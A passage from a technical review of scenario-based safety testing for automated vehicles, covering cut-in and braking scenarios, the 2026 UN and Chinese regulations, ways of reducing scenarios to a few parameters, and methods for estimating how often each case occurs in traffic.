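The US safety standard FMVSS 127 requires cars and other light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians and for a vehicle ahead that is stopped, slower or braking. It has no cut-in test. Emergency braking is a last resort when the driver has not reacted, whereas a system that controls speed continuously has to decide how early to respond to a car that is still crossing the lane marking. NHTSA issued the rule in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The main US carmakers' association challenged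 it in court in January 2025.

NHTSA included a cut-in in its 2019 draft tests for traffic jam assistance, and Schnelle and colleagues used these tests in their own trials. A vehicle moves into the space between the ego vehicle and the one ahead, and brakes during or after the lane change. This combines a cut-in with a braking lead vehicle and is harder than a cut-in at constant speed. In another draft test, the lead vehicle stops, sets off again and then brakes hard to a second stop.

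### What the choice leaves out

Car-following and cut-in scenarios don't include junctions, pedestrians or oncoming traffic. Angle, pedestrian and head-on collisions together accounted for nearly half of fatal US crashes in 2023. The omission is reasonable for a system that works only on motorways, but a robotaxi encounters junctions, pedestrians and oncoming traffic on an ordinary trip.

Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers concentrated on simple scenarios mainly because of the vehicles available at the time. Most commercial systems had low levels of automation, so there was little demand for methods that could handle complex streets and little field data to build them from. Now that several manufacturers have announced systems that drive from one parking space to another, Zhou and colleagues consider tests of following and lane changing insufficient.

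The usual reply is that an automated vehicle must at least handle these situations. This is a good reason to keep the tests, since a vehicle that runs into a braking car on a clear, straight road is plainly not ready for a city. But it does not answer the objection, because passing a basic test is only weak evidence that a vehicle can handle something harder.

Simple scenarios may also be useful as parts of complex ones. To cover every type of road, Zhou and colleagues propose a model with at most three lanes and six surrounding road users. The model represents a pedestrian stepping into the road as an agent that changes lanes with no forward speed, much like a very slow cut-in, and a red light as a virtual obstacle in the lane. If this simplification holds, much of what researchers have learned about cut-ins also applies in cities.

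The simplified model ignores the pedestrian's exact position across the lane. It also treats pedestrians like any other agent, with different limits on speed and acceleration, although a person may hesitate, turn back or step out from behind a van. Zhou and colleagues returned to car-following for their most exact results. They proved that the set of safe cases has a convenient geometric shape only for car-following, and they ranked production vehicles by their adaptive cruise control.

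Schnelle and colleagues object to the existing tests for a different reason. In Waymo's trials, they let the vehicle choose its own path and speed, as Rao and colleagues recommend, and it often slowed down before the intended conflict developed. The testers therefore had to change the procedures. Waymo has an interest in how others rate its vehicles, but the problem is real, because testers may learn little from a late-reaction test when the vehicle avoids needing to react late.

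### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of international rules for fully driverless systems, covering roads from motorways to complex city streets (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, adopted as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

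Neither text relies mainly on a fixed list of manoeuvres. Manufacturers must present a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's article *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, they also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. The automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

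The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Cut-ins and car-following therefore lose the central place they have in UN Regulation No. 157, but they can still serve as evidence. Manufacturers must validate their systems in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The global regulation also provides for confirmatory track tests. A safety case for a motorway system would hardly be credible without both scenarios, but they might be a minor part of the evidence for a delivery vehicle that stays on slow city streets.

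Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, calls the safety case a departure from traditional vehicle regulation and welcomes rules that do not depend on a particular use. Khastgir's research group at the University of Warwick contributed to the rules. The safety case answers much of Zhou and colleagues' objection, since a manufacturer has to cover the situations its vehicle will encounter, but it makes results harder to compare. Two manufacturers could test cut-ins at different gaps and speeds and both present a persuasive case, so more depends on the assessors' skill.

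The change is also less abrupt than it looks. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation, and its track tests are only a minimum. The European Union rule on fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, supplements its tests with manufacturer documentation and a safety management system.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The global technical regulation has no direct legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA sought public comments on the draft to help decide the US position.

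A UN task force on exchanging scenario information will hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that in November seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, proposed a second phase of work on the new rules, with final draft amendments due by January 2029.

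### China's mandatory standard

China has combined a safety case with standardised tests. Its first mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4 but excludes automated parking. The authorities published it on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028.

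Assessment under the Chinese standard consists of a review of the manufacturer's ability to ensure safety, a review of its safety documents, and confirmatory tests by an independent organisation, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). As in the UN rules, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and attentive driver. The standard differs from those rules mainly in its testing. In June, China's industry ministry said that the standard, then awaiting approval, covered the core of the UN global regulation and added standardised test scenarios, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*.

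The confirmatory tests follow separate national standards for tracks, public roads and simulation. These standards are voluntary, but they carry much more weight when tests under a mandatory standard are based on them. China also adopted a modified version of ISO 34502 in 2025, so the grid of motorway scenarios that began with Japanese manufacturers is now part of the Chinese system.

Car-following and cut-in tests will probably be only a small part of the track programme. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft local standard for passenger cars, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle*, includes ten groups of tests. One group covers responses to the movements of surrounding vehicles, and others cover traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians, emergency manoeuvres and handing control back to a driver. In September 2026 the authorities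 published a draft mandatory standard for checking whether automated vehicles obey traffic law, and this may add further tests.

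## Describing a scenario with a few parameters

A recording of a cut-in shows the position and speed of each vehicle many times a second. Testers replace most of this detail with a few numbers and simple assumptions, for example that the other vehicle holds its speed, to create a test case they can vary and repeat. This makes testing practical, but it can turn a cut-in that a system would fail into one that it passes.

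### Parameters for a cut-in

The United Nations lists the parameters for its critical scenarios in Annex 3 of Regulation No. 157. Five of them define a basic cut-in:

- the initial speed of the ego vehicle
- the initial speed of the other vehicle
- the longitudinal gap, from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the other one
- the lateral gap, between the facing sides of the two vehicles
- the lateral speed, at which the other vehicle moves sideways

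An analyst can extract these parameters from a recording by finding the moment when the other vehicle starts to move sideways and reading off both speeds and both gaps. Dividing the distance the vehicle moves sideways by the time it takes gives its average lateral speed.

The lateral gap and lateral speed determine how much the longitudinal gap shrinks before the vehicles begin to overlap laterally. If two cars 1.8 m wide are each in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, the lateral gap is 1.7 m. The cars begin to overlap after 1.7 s at a lateral speed of 1 m/s, and after 3.4 s at 0.5 m/s. If the ego vehicle is closing in at 30 km/h and does not react, the longitudinal gap shrinks by 14 m in the faster cut-in and 28 m in the slower one. But the slower cut-in gives the ego vehicle twice as long to react.

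For a cut-out, the annex adds the speed of the vehicle that comes into view and its distance from the one leaving the lane.

Rao and colleagues describe the lane change by its length along the road instead of its lateral speed, and suggest lengths of 5 to 45 m. If testers keep the length at 45 m but raise the car's speed from 40 to 80 km/h, the lane change takes about 2 s instead of 4 s, so the lateral speed doubles. They also include braking by the other vehicle, at up to 0.3 g during the lane change and up to 1.5 g after it.

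### Parameters for a braking lead vehicle

Describing a test with a braking lead vehicle requires the initial speed, the gap, the lead vehicle's maximum deceleration and the rate at which that deceleration builds up. Testers can state the gap in metres or as a time headway. Headway makes tests at different speeds easier to compare, since a gap of 30 m is about 1 s at 110 km/h but 2.7 s at 40 km/h. If the ego vehicle chooses its own following distance, as Rao and colleagues recommend, the gap depends on how the system drives, and the tester no longer sets it.

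The rate at which deceleration builds up, or jerk, is easy to overlook. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at the same speed when the lead vehicle starts braking, up to 6 m/s², and the ego vehicle does not react for the first two seconds. In that time, the gap shrinks by 9.3 m if the lead vehicle reaches full deceleration in 0.5 s, but by only 4 m if it takes 2 s.

However, a gradual build-up can make the scenario harder in one respect, by delaying when the driver perceives a risk. One model driver in the UN regulation perceives a risk only once the lead vehicle's deceleration exceeds 5 m/s². With the gradual build-up, the deceleration takes 1.7 s to reach this threshold instead of 0.4 s, and the gap has shrunk by then by 2.3 m instead of about 0.1 m.

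### Road and weather

The UN annex also lists the number and width of lanes, the gradient, the lane markings, the road surface and its friction, the lighting and the weather. Rao and colleagues add curvature and the angle of the sun, among others. Friction limits how hard both vehicles can brake, lighting affects what the sensors detect, and an empty adjacent lane may let the ego vehicle steer around the danger.

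The same weather parameter can also mean different things in different tests. Rao and colleagues focus on scenarios in which the simulator sends correct information about the surroundings directly to the software that plans the vehicle's movements. Adding rain to such a test can show whether the system slows down for a slippery road, but not whether its camera would miss a car in the spray.

Testers cannot always combine values, even if each is within its suggested range. Rao and colleagues suggest lead-vehicle decelerations of up to 1.5 g, but tyres limit a car's braking to about 1 g even on a dry road.

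### Few parameters or many

The shortest useful description of a cut-in has two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed. Liu and colleagues use this description, as do Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*. It leaves out the ego vehicle's own speed. If the other vehicle holds its speed, the gap changes in the same way under a given amount of braking whether the ego vehicle is doing 110 km/h behind a car doing 80 or 50 km/h behind one doing 20. The ego vehicle's speed still matters if the system responds differently at different speeds, or if the other vehicle brakes to a stop.

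At the other extreme, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) began with 103 numbers for each cut-in: the other vehicle's speed and lateral position at 50 moments each, the duration, the ego vehicle's initial speed and the initial longitudinal distance.

A long list of parameters preserves almost everything about a scenario but makes it practically impossible to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. De Gelder and colleagues had 289 recorded cut-ins. If each parameter is divided into ten intervals, there are on average about three recordings per combination with two parameters, but with five parameters, more than 99% of the combinations have no recording. A description with too few parameters, however, leaves out some of the variety in real traffic.

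De Gelder and colleagues addressed this with singular value decomposition, a statistical method that finds the main patterns of variation in a large set of numbers. For a braking lead vehicle, it works as follows:

1. Describe each recorded event by 53 numbers: the lead vehicle's acceleration at 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap.
2. Scale the numbers so that the 50 accelerations together carry as much weight as each of the other three.
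3. Calculate the average event. Then find the pattern of departures from it that accounts for the most variation, the pattern that accounts for most of what remains, and so on.
4. Keep only the first few patterns, and describe each event by how much of each pattern to add to the average.

With *d* patterns, the approximation is

**x** ≈ **m** + *c*₁**u**₁ + *c*₂**u**₂ + … + *c*<sub>d</sub>**u**<sub>d</sub>

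Here **m** is the average event and the **u**'s are the patterns, which are the same for every event. The *c*'s are the few numbers that describe a particular event.

In the recording where the follower had to brake hardest on average, the first four *c*'s are 2.21, 0.30, −0.03 and 2.16. The average time gap is 1.49 s, and one unit of each pattern changes it by 0.28, −0.06, 0.29 and −0.08 s. The reconstructed time gap is therefore 1.49 + 0.62 − 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.17 = 1.91 s, the same as in the recording. The four numbers also give the duration, the initial speed and a smoothed version of the braking that leaves out its brief changes.

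The table gives the share of the total variation that the first few patterns explain.

| Patterns kept | Cut-in | Braking lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 2 | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 94.5% |

To decide how many patterns to keep, de Gelder and colleagues generated 10,000 new events from each version of the model and compared them with recordings they had set aside. Their score also penalises events that are too similar to the recordings used to build the model. The best (lowest) score came with four patterns for a braking lead vehicle and three for a cut-in.

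Hand-picked parameters scored worse than the patterns, where a lower score is better. For a braking lead vehicle, four parameters scored 2.65 and the four patterns scored 0.84. For a cut-in, five parameters scored 1.70 and the three patterns scored 1.30. The comparison somewhat favours the patterns, because the score measures differences on the same weighted scale that the decomposition uses to find the patterns.

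The coefficients *c* also have no simple physical meaning. Adding one unit of the first pattern shortens the event by 1.5 s, lengthens the time gap by 0.28 s, and also changes the speed and braking. A regulator can require a cut-in at 20 m, but a required first coefficient of 2.21 would mean little to anyone without the original data.

### How simplification changes the verdict

A simplified scenario can closely resemble the original and still lead to a different test result. De Gelder and Op den Camp examined this by simulating real motorway events and simplified versions of the same events. They selected the more demanding events from highD, the German drone recordings mentioned earlier.

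| Scenario | Events found | Events kept | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 2,992 | 362 | 3,620 |
| Cut-out | 3,069 | 819 | 8,190 |
| Braking lead vehicle | 20,351 | 482 | 4,820 |

For the braking lead vehicle, De Gelder and Op den Camp kept events with a deceleration above 2 m/s². The recordings contained no crashes or near-crashes, and simulations with the original gaps would have produced no collisions, so they ran each event ten times, with initial headways from 2 s down to 0.2 s. The other vehicles moved as recorded, but many of the gaps were much shorter than in the recordings.

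They compared seven simplified versions of the cut-in:

| Version | Numbers used, apart from the gap | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the UN regulation | Both forward speeds, lateral speed | The other vehicle's speeds stay constant |
| With acceleration | The same, plus the other vehicle's average acceleration | Its acceleration stays constant |
| Instant lane change | Both forward speeds | It enters the lane all at once |
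| Instant lane change with acceleration | Both forward speeds, average acceleration | It enters the lane all at once |
| Compressed (three versions) | 3, 4 or 5 numbers from singular value decomposition | A few patterns describe its movement |

The cut-out versions followed the same scheme, with an extra vehicle ahead and 3, 5 or 7 compressed numbers. For the braking lead vehicle, two versions used its initial speed, final speed and average deceleration. One assumed steady braking, and the other assumed braking that rose and fell smoothly. Three more versions used 3, 4 or 5 compressed numbers.

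A simulation failed on one criterion if the vehicles collided, on another if the time to collision fell to 1 s or less, and on a third if the "brake threat number" reached 0.8. The brake threat number measures how difficult it is to avoid a collision by braking. When it is above 1, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

Four model drivers took the place of the automated vehicle. Two brake only when the time to collision falls below a threshold, and the other two respond earlier. The table shows how often they collided in the original, unsimplified events.

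| Model driver | Cut-in | Cut-out | Braking lead vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule from the UN regulation | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful and competent driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

De Gelder and Op den Camp measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the original failures that the simplified version also fails. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified version that are also failures in the original. The F1 score is

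F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It equals 1 if both versions fail exactly the same cases. It is more informative here than the percentage of changed verdicts because failures can be rare. If the test missed all 21 cut-out collisions of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, only 0.3% of the verdicts would change, even though the test is meant to find those collisions.

For cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration to the regulation-based version improved the agreement. Treating the lane change as instant usually made the agreement much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and often failed cases that it passed in the original. Four or five compressed numbers generally worked best, although three had scored best for resemblance in the earlier work by de Gelder and colleagues.

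For cut-outs, the simplified version could instead miss failures that occurred in the original. With an instant lane change and constant speeds, it missed so many that the two models that respond early scored almost zero. Once the description included acceleration, it made almost no difference whether the lane change was instant. Describing the scenario with three or five compressed numbers was not enough for these two models.

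For a braking lead vehicle, the versions with average deceleration also missed many failures, and the versions with five compressed numbers gave the best results. The average doesn't show when the hardest braking happens. A lead vehicle that slows from 30 to 15 m/s in 5 s has an average deceleration of 3 m/s². With steady braking, it travels 112.5 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s² for 2 s and then at 1 m/s² for 3 s, it travels only 97.5 m, so the simplified version gives the follower 15 m more room than the original. If the order of the braking is reversed, it travels 127.5 m.

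All five versions scored perfectly in tests of the threshold rule with a braking lead vehicle when the criterion was time to collision or the brake threat number. This is weak evidence for any of them, because the rule failed 4,819 of the 4,820 original simulations on both criteria, and almost any description would match the original when nearly every case fails.

De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend amending the UN regulation so that approval also requires justifying the chosen parameters. Their results support this, although they tested simple driver models on German motorway data rather than real automated vehicles. They expect more detailed simulators to need more parameters, for example to describe rain.

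### A cut-in with braking

The cut-in from the first section shows how one missing parameter can change the result. The ego vehicle was travelling at 110 km/h when another car cut in 20 m ahead at a steady 80 km/h. The model driver started braking after a 0.75 s delay, took another 0.6 s to reach full braking at about 7.6 m/s², and avoided a collision with 6.8 m to spare.

If the other car also brakes at 3 m/s² during the lane change, close to the upper limit that Rao and colleagues suggest, the gap shrinks by 7.1 m during the 0.75 s delay and the closing speed rises from 8.3 to 10.6 m/s. The gap shrinks by another 6.4 m while the ego vehicle's braking builds up, which leaves 6.5 m at a closing speed of 10.1 m/s.

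Because the other car is still slowing down, full braking reduces the closing speed by only 4.6 m/s each second. The ego vehicle needs a gap of about 11 m to match the other car's speed but has only 6.5 m, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of nearly 24 km/h.

| Other car's deceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | Avoided with 6.8 m to spare |
| 1 m/s² | Avoided with 4.1 m to spare |
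| 2 m/s² | Avoided with 0.5 m to spare |
| 3 m/s² | Collision at nearly 24 km/h |

All four cut-ins have the same initial gap, speeds and time to collision. If the description omits the other car's deceleration, they count as a single case with a passing result.

The missing parameter changes the outcome only at some gaps. At a gap of 10 m, the driver crashes regardless of the parameter's value, and at 60 m the driver avoids a collision in all four cases.

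In some of NHTSA's draft tests for traffic jam assistance, all the vehicles start at 25 mph (40 km/h) and the one changing lanes brakes at 0.1 g as it does so. If it held its speed, the gap would never close, and even a system that did nothing would pass. With the braking, the gap shrinks by 4.4 m in the first 3 s if the system does nothing. The lane-changing vehicle then brakes harder, at 0.3 or 0.5 g, once it has completed the lane change.

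### When to drop a parameter

Whether a detail matters depends on the system under test. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a scenario has to specify the colour of the vehicle ahead if the system responds differently to different colours, but not otherwise. The same applies to lateral speed, road friction and every other parameter.

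A tester can drop a parameter if varying it across its realistic range does not change whether the system meets the chosen criterion. The most important cases to check are those the system only just passes or fails. If fixing the parameter at a harsh value causes only unnecessary failures, the tester may still accept the simpler scenario as a cautious test, though it may reject safe systems. The tester has to keep the parameter if dropping it hides failures that occur in the full recordings. The tester should repeat the check after any software update that changes how the system responds.

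## Measuring how often each case occurs in traffic

A failed test case matters more if the situation comes up every week than if it comes up once in a million kilometres. Testers therefore estimate exposure, which has two parts: how many cut-ins or braking lead vehicles a car meets per kilometre, and how the gaps and speeds vary from one event to the next. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record ordinary traffic.
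2. Find the relevant events with an automatic rule.
3. Extract the parameters of each event.
4. Fit a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of parameter values.
5. Check the distribution against recorded events left out of the fitting.

Choices at each step can greatly change the estimated risk. In one comparison, two ways of fitting the same recordings gave crash probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40.

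### Recording traffic

Researchers record traffic either from vehicles on the road or from above. In the Safety Pilot programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, 98 cars carried cameras that measured the distance to other vehicles and the position of the lane markings (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, 2016). Such cars can record whole trips on many kinds of road, but the cameras' distance error was about 5% at 45 m and 10% at 90 m.

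A drone measures every vehicle in view. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed 110,000 vehicles at six German motorway sites in 16.5 hours for *The highD Dataset* (2018). Drivers do not notice a drone, but conspicuous sensors on a measurement car might affect how people drive around it, according to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021). However, each highD recording covers only a little over 400 m of road, which a car at 110 km/h crosses in about 13 s.

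Three other sources cover different traffic. Liu and colleagues took cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a collection of short clips recorded by self-driving test cars in US cities. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used similar clips from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Construction Test Set and Risk Assessment of Cut-in Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used AD4CHE, which contains drone recordings of congested Chinese roads.

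| Source | Place | Cut-ins found | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Pilot | Ann Arbor area, all road types | 403,581 or 414,770 | One region, errors in long gaps |
| highD | Motorways near Cologne | 2,992 | Little slow traffic, short stretches of road |
| Argoverse 2 | US cities | 11,701 | Few motorways, short clips |
| Waymo Open Motion | US cities, including San Francisco and Phoenix | 3,878 | Clips of 9.1 s, only near a Waymo vehicle |
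| AD4CHE | Two congested Chinese motorway sections | 64 | No free-flowing traffic, very few events |

A much larger collection comes from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) analyses 17.7 million events with a braking lead vehicle. The cars send a report only if the customer has consented and the assistance systems detect a critical situation, so the data omit any danger that the sensors failed to recognise. To turn these reports into exposure, the manufacturer also needs to know how often such situations occur per kilometre.

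### Detecting cut-ins

Zhao and colleagues checked each lane change at the moment the centre line of the other vehicle crossed the lane marking. They counted it if it met three conditions:

- The instrumented car was travelling at between 2 and 40 m/s (7 and 144 km/h).
- The other vehicle's speed was in the same range.
- The gap between them was between 0.1 and 75 m.

Applying this rule produced 403,581 lane changes. *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the 98 cars drove just over 2 million miles. Each car therefore met a lane change an average of about every 8 km. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports 414,770 cut-ins from the same programme. That study considered gaps of up to 90 m, which may explain some of the difference.

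Stricter conditions reduce the count much more:

| Recordings | Condition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Pilot | Speeds and gap within the limits above | 403,581 |
| Safety Pilot | Same, and the gap is closing | 173,692 |
| highD | Any complete lane change | 5,600 |
| highD | Lane change ahead of another vehicle | 2,992 |
| highD | Same, at least 5% slower and less than 2 s ahead | 362 |
| AD4CHE | Vehicle track with at least one lane change | 563 |
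| AD4CHE | Same, and the vehicle behind slows by more than 0.45 m/s² on average | 64 |

Vehicles in the highD recordings covered about 45,000 km, so a driver met a cut-in every 15 km on average under the broader definition and every 124 km under the stricter one. A tester can use either rate but has to keep to the same definition throughout. Multiplying the broader rate by a crash probability calculated only for cut-ins that meet the stricter definition would overstate the risk about eightfold.

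The condition used for AD4CHE has a weakness because it depends on how the driver behind reacted. If that driver was distracted and did not brake, the condition discards the cut-in, no matter how close it was.

### Extracting the parameters

Before measuring a cut-in's gap and speeds, the analyst has to decide when the lane change began. Olleja (2026), in *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, proposes the moment when the vehicle's sideways speed reaches 0.15 m/s. If it never reaches that speed, the lane change begins when the vehicle is moving towards the new lane and within 5 cm of the lane marking.

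The threshold of 0.15 m/s is a compromise. In 90% of driving without lane changes, vehicles moved sideways at no more than 0.17 m/s, so this threshold counts some ordinary wandering as a lane change. With a threshold of 0.20 m/s or more, however, the speed condition had no effect, because the distance to the marking decided every case.

Because the gap can shrink by many metres during a lane change, analysts cannot simply pool data sets that measure it at different moments.

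### Fitting a distribution

The simplest method is to count the cut-ins at each combination of gap and speed difference. Feng and colleagues divided gaps into 2 m steps and speed differences into 0.4 m/s steps, which gave 3,420 cells. With 414,770 cut-ins, each cell holds 121 on average. The 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2 would give about three per cell, and the highD cut-ins would give fewer than one. The cells with short gaps and high closing speeds, which matter most for safety, hold far fewer than the average. Smaller data sets therefore need a smooth distribution to fill in the empty cells.

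One option is to fit a standard formula with a few adjustable constants, as Zhao and colleagues did for 1/gap and 1/(time to collision). Taking reciprocals turns the rare short gaps into large values in the tail of the distribution. But Huang and colleagues point out that the many harmless cut-ins dominate the fit, so the curve can be badly wrong in the tail. They split the range into pieces and fitted each one separately, weighting it by its share of the events. The resulting curve follows the data more closely but can jump where two pieces meet.

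A mixture model adds several simple distributions together:

*f*(**x**) = *w*₁*f*₁(**x**) + *w*₂*f*₂(**x**) + … + *w*<sub>K</sub>*f*<sub>K</sub>(**x**)

Here **x** is a set of parameter values, such as a gap and a closing speed. Each *f*<sub>k</sub> is usually a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with its own centre, spread and correlations, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and components and calculates how likely each event is to belong to each component. It then uses those probabilities to update the weights and components, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

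Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability over every recorded event and averages the bumps:

*f*(**x**) = (1 / *N**h*<sup>d</sup>) × Σ *K*((**x** − **x**<sub>i</sub>) / *h*)

Here *N* is the number of events, *d* the number of parameters, **x**<sub>i</sub> the values recorded for event *i*, *K* the shape of the bump, and *h* the bandwidth, which sets the bump's width. Narrow bumps reproduce chance features of the sample, while wide ones blur real patterns and spread probability into extreme cases that nobody recorded.

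### Why the parameters are not independent

Multiplying separately fitted probabilities for the gap and the closing speed is correct only if the two are independent. It would be easier than fitting them jointly, but the AD4CHE cut-ins show how large the error can be when they are dependent.

In those 64 cut-ins, the gap averaged 5.46 m (standard deviation 1.21 m) and the closing speed averaged −1.62 m/s (standard deviation 1.73 m/s). The average closing speed is negative because most vehicles cutting in were faster than the one behind. Shi and colleagues' figures imply a correlation of 0.53 between gap and closing speed, so slower vehicles tended to leave more room. On their fitted line, a vehicle 3 m/s faster than the one behind cut in at 4.8 m on average, and one 3 m/s slower at 7.2 m.

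Suppose a tester wants to know how often a cut-in has a gap of at most 4 m and a closing speed of at least 2 m/s, which together give a time to collision of 2 s or less. If both quantities follow normal distributions, 11.3% of cut-ins have such a short gap and 1.8% have such a high closing speed. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.2%, or about 200 in every 100,000 cut-ins. The table compares this with the results when the correlation between gap and closing speed is included.

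| Assumption | Such cases per 100,000 cut-ins |
|---|---|
| Gap and closing speed independent | 200 |
| Correlation of 0.53, as in the data | 3 |
| Correlation of −0.53 | 970 |

Assuming independence overstates the frequency of these cases by a factor of nearly 70, so a test set drawn this way would contain many cut-ins that real drivers hardly ever make. If impatient drivers both cut in closer and drove more slowly than the vehicle behind, as in the last row, the same assumption would understate the frequency almost fivefold. The exact figures depend on the normal distribution holding far from the average, and 64 events are too few to confirm that it does.

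Some pairs of parameters are close to independent. In the Safety Pilot data, Zhao and colleagues found that the gap had very little effect on the time to collision, so they modelled the two separately for a given speed of the vehicle cutting in. Gap and closing speed are still linked in this model, because closing speed equals the gap divided by the time to collision and so tends to be higher at longer gaps.

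A copula model lets the analyst fit each parameter separately without assuming independence, by then fitting a function that describes how the parameters vary together. The standard version, the Gaussian copula, allows only a simple pattern of dependence. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared it with a mixture of normal distributions and with a hybrid of the two. In one of their two braking scenarios, the mixture gave the recorded events a probability density about 14 times as high as the Gaussian copula did, on a geometric average. In the other scenario, the two differed by a factor of only about 1.4, and the hybrid did best.

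### Checking the fit

Analysts usually check a distribution by setting some events aside, fitting the distribution to the rest, and calculating how probable it makes the events they set aside. They average the logarithms of these probabilities to get the mean log-likelihood, and a higher value means a better fit. But most recorded events are harmless, so a distribution can score well and still be wrong about the few combinations of values that lead to crashes.

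In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) described 2,916 highD cut-ins by four parameters. They fitted the data once with kernel density estimation and once with a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple bell-shaped distribution to match the data. They then simulated a model driver in cut-ins drawn from each distribution.

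With more than 30% of the data, the normalizing flow was clearly better at predicting the held-out events. For the most extreme of those events, kernel density estimation did better when data were scarce, and the two methods were about equal otherwise. Yet kernel density estimation gave a collision probability roughly 40 times higher than the flow did. The true probability is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which estimate is closer.

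For both methods, the estimated risk fell as the amount of data grew. With kernel density estimation, the risk is higher for small data sets because the method uses wider bumps when there are fewer events, which puts more probability on extreme cases. A small data set can therefore make a vehicle look more dangerous than it is.

When de Gelder and colleagues used all the data, 50 runs with kernel density estimation gave almost identical results, because the method always produces the same distribution from the same events. Repeating the calculation therefore does not reveal how uncertain the distribution is. Testers would learn more about that uncertainty by fitting several kinds of distribution and reporting the range of results.

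### Recordings contain almost no crashes

The highD recordings contain no crashes or near-crashes, so any crash probability based on them is an extrapolation. Some researchers generate artificial crashes by changing how the following driver behaves in recorded events. Olleja tested this on events in which the lead vehicle braked at more than 2 m/s², replacing the following driver with one who never reacts.

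The events came from highD and from 211 near-crashes in SHRP2, a US study of more than 3,000 volunteers driving cars fitted with cameras and sensors. Olleja compared the artificial crashes generated from these events with 180 real rear-end crashes from a German database. The highD crashes were less severe than the real ones and left the following driver more time to react. The crashes generated from near-crashes left about as much time as the real ones but were still less severe. In simulation, automatic emergency braking prevented more of the artificial crashes than of the real ones, so a developer who relied on artificial crashes would overestimate the benefit of automatic braking.

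Olleja gives two main reasons. The first is that lead vehicles rarely brake hard in everyday traffic. The second is that in more than half of the real crashes, the following driver came up behind a slow or stationary vehicle that was not braking, and the method could not produce crashes of this kind.

If two cars travel at 110 km/h with a headway of 1 s, the gap *g* between them is 30.6 m. If the lead car then brakes at a constant rate *a* and the follower keeps its speed, they collide at a closing speed of √(2*ag*), provided the lead car is still moving.

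| Lead vehicle | Time until impact | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 4.5 s | 49 km/h |
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 2.8 s | 80 km/h |
| Already stationary | Depends on the distance | 110 km/h |

The German database includes only crashes that injured someone, which exaggerates the difference in severity between its crashes and the artificial ones. However, the artificial crashes assume a driver who never reacts, which is close to the worst case, and Olleja notes that a more realistic driver model would make them milder still. Better data on the ends of traffic jams would help, but a drone would have to be above the right place to record it. In later work, Olleja combined everyday recordings with reconstructed crashes to generate crashes at all levels of severity.

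### Different places and traffic conditions

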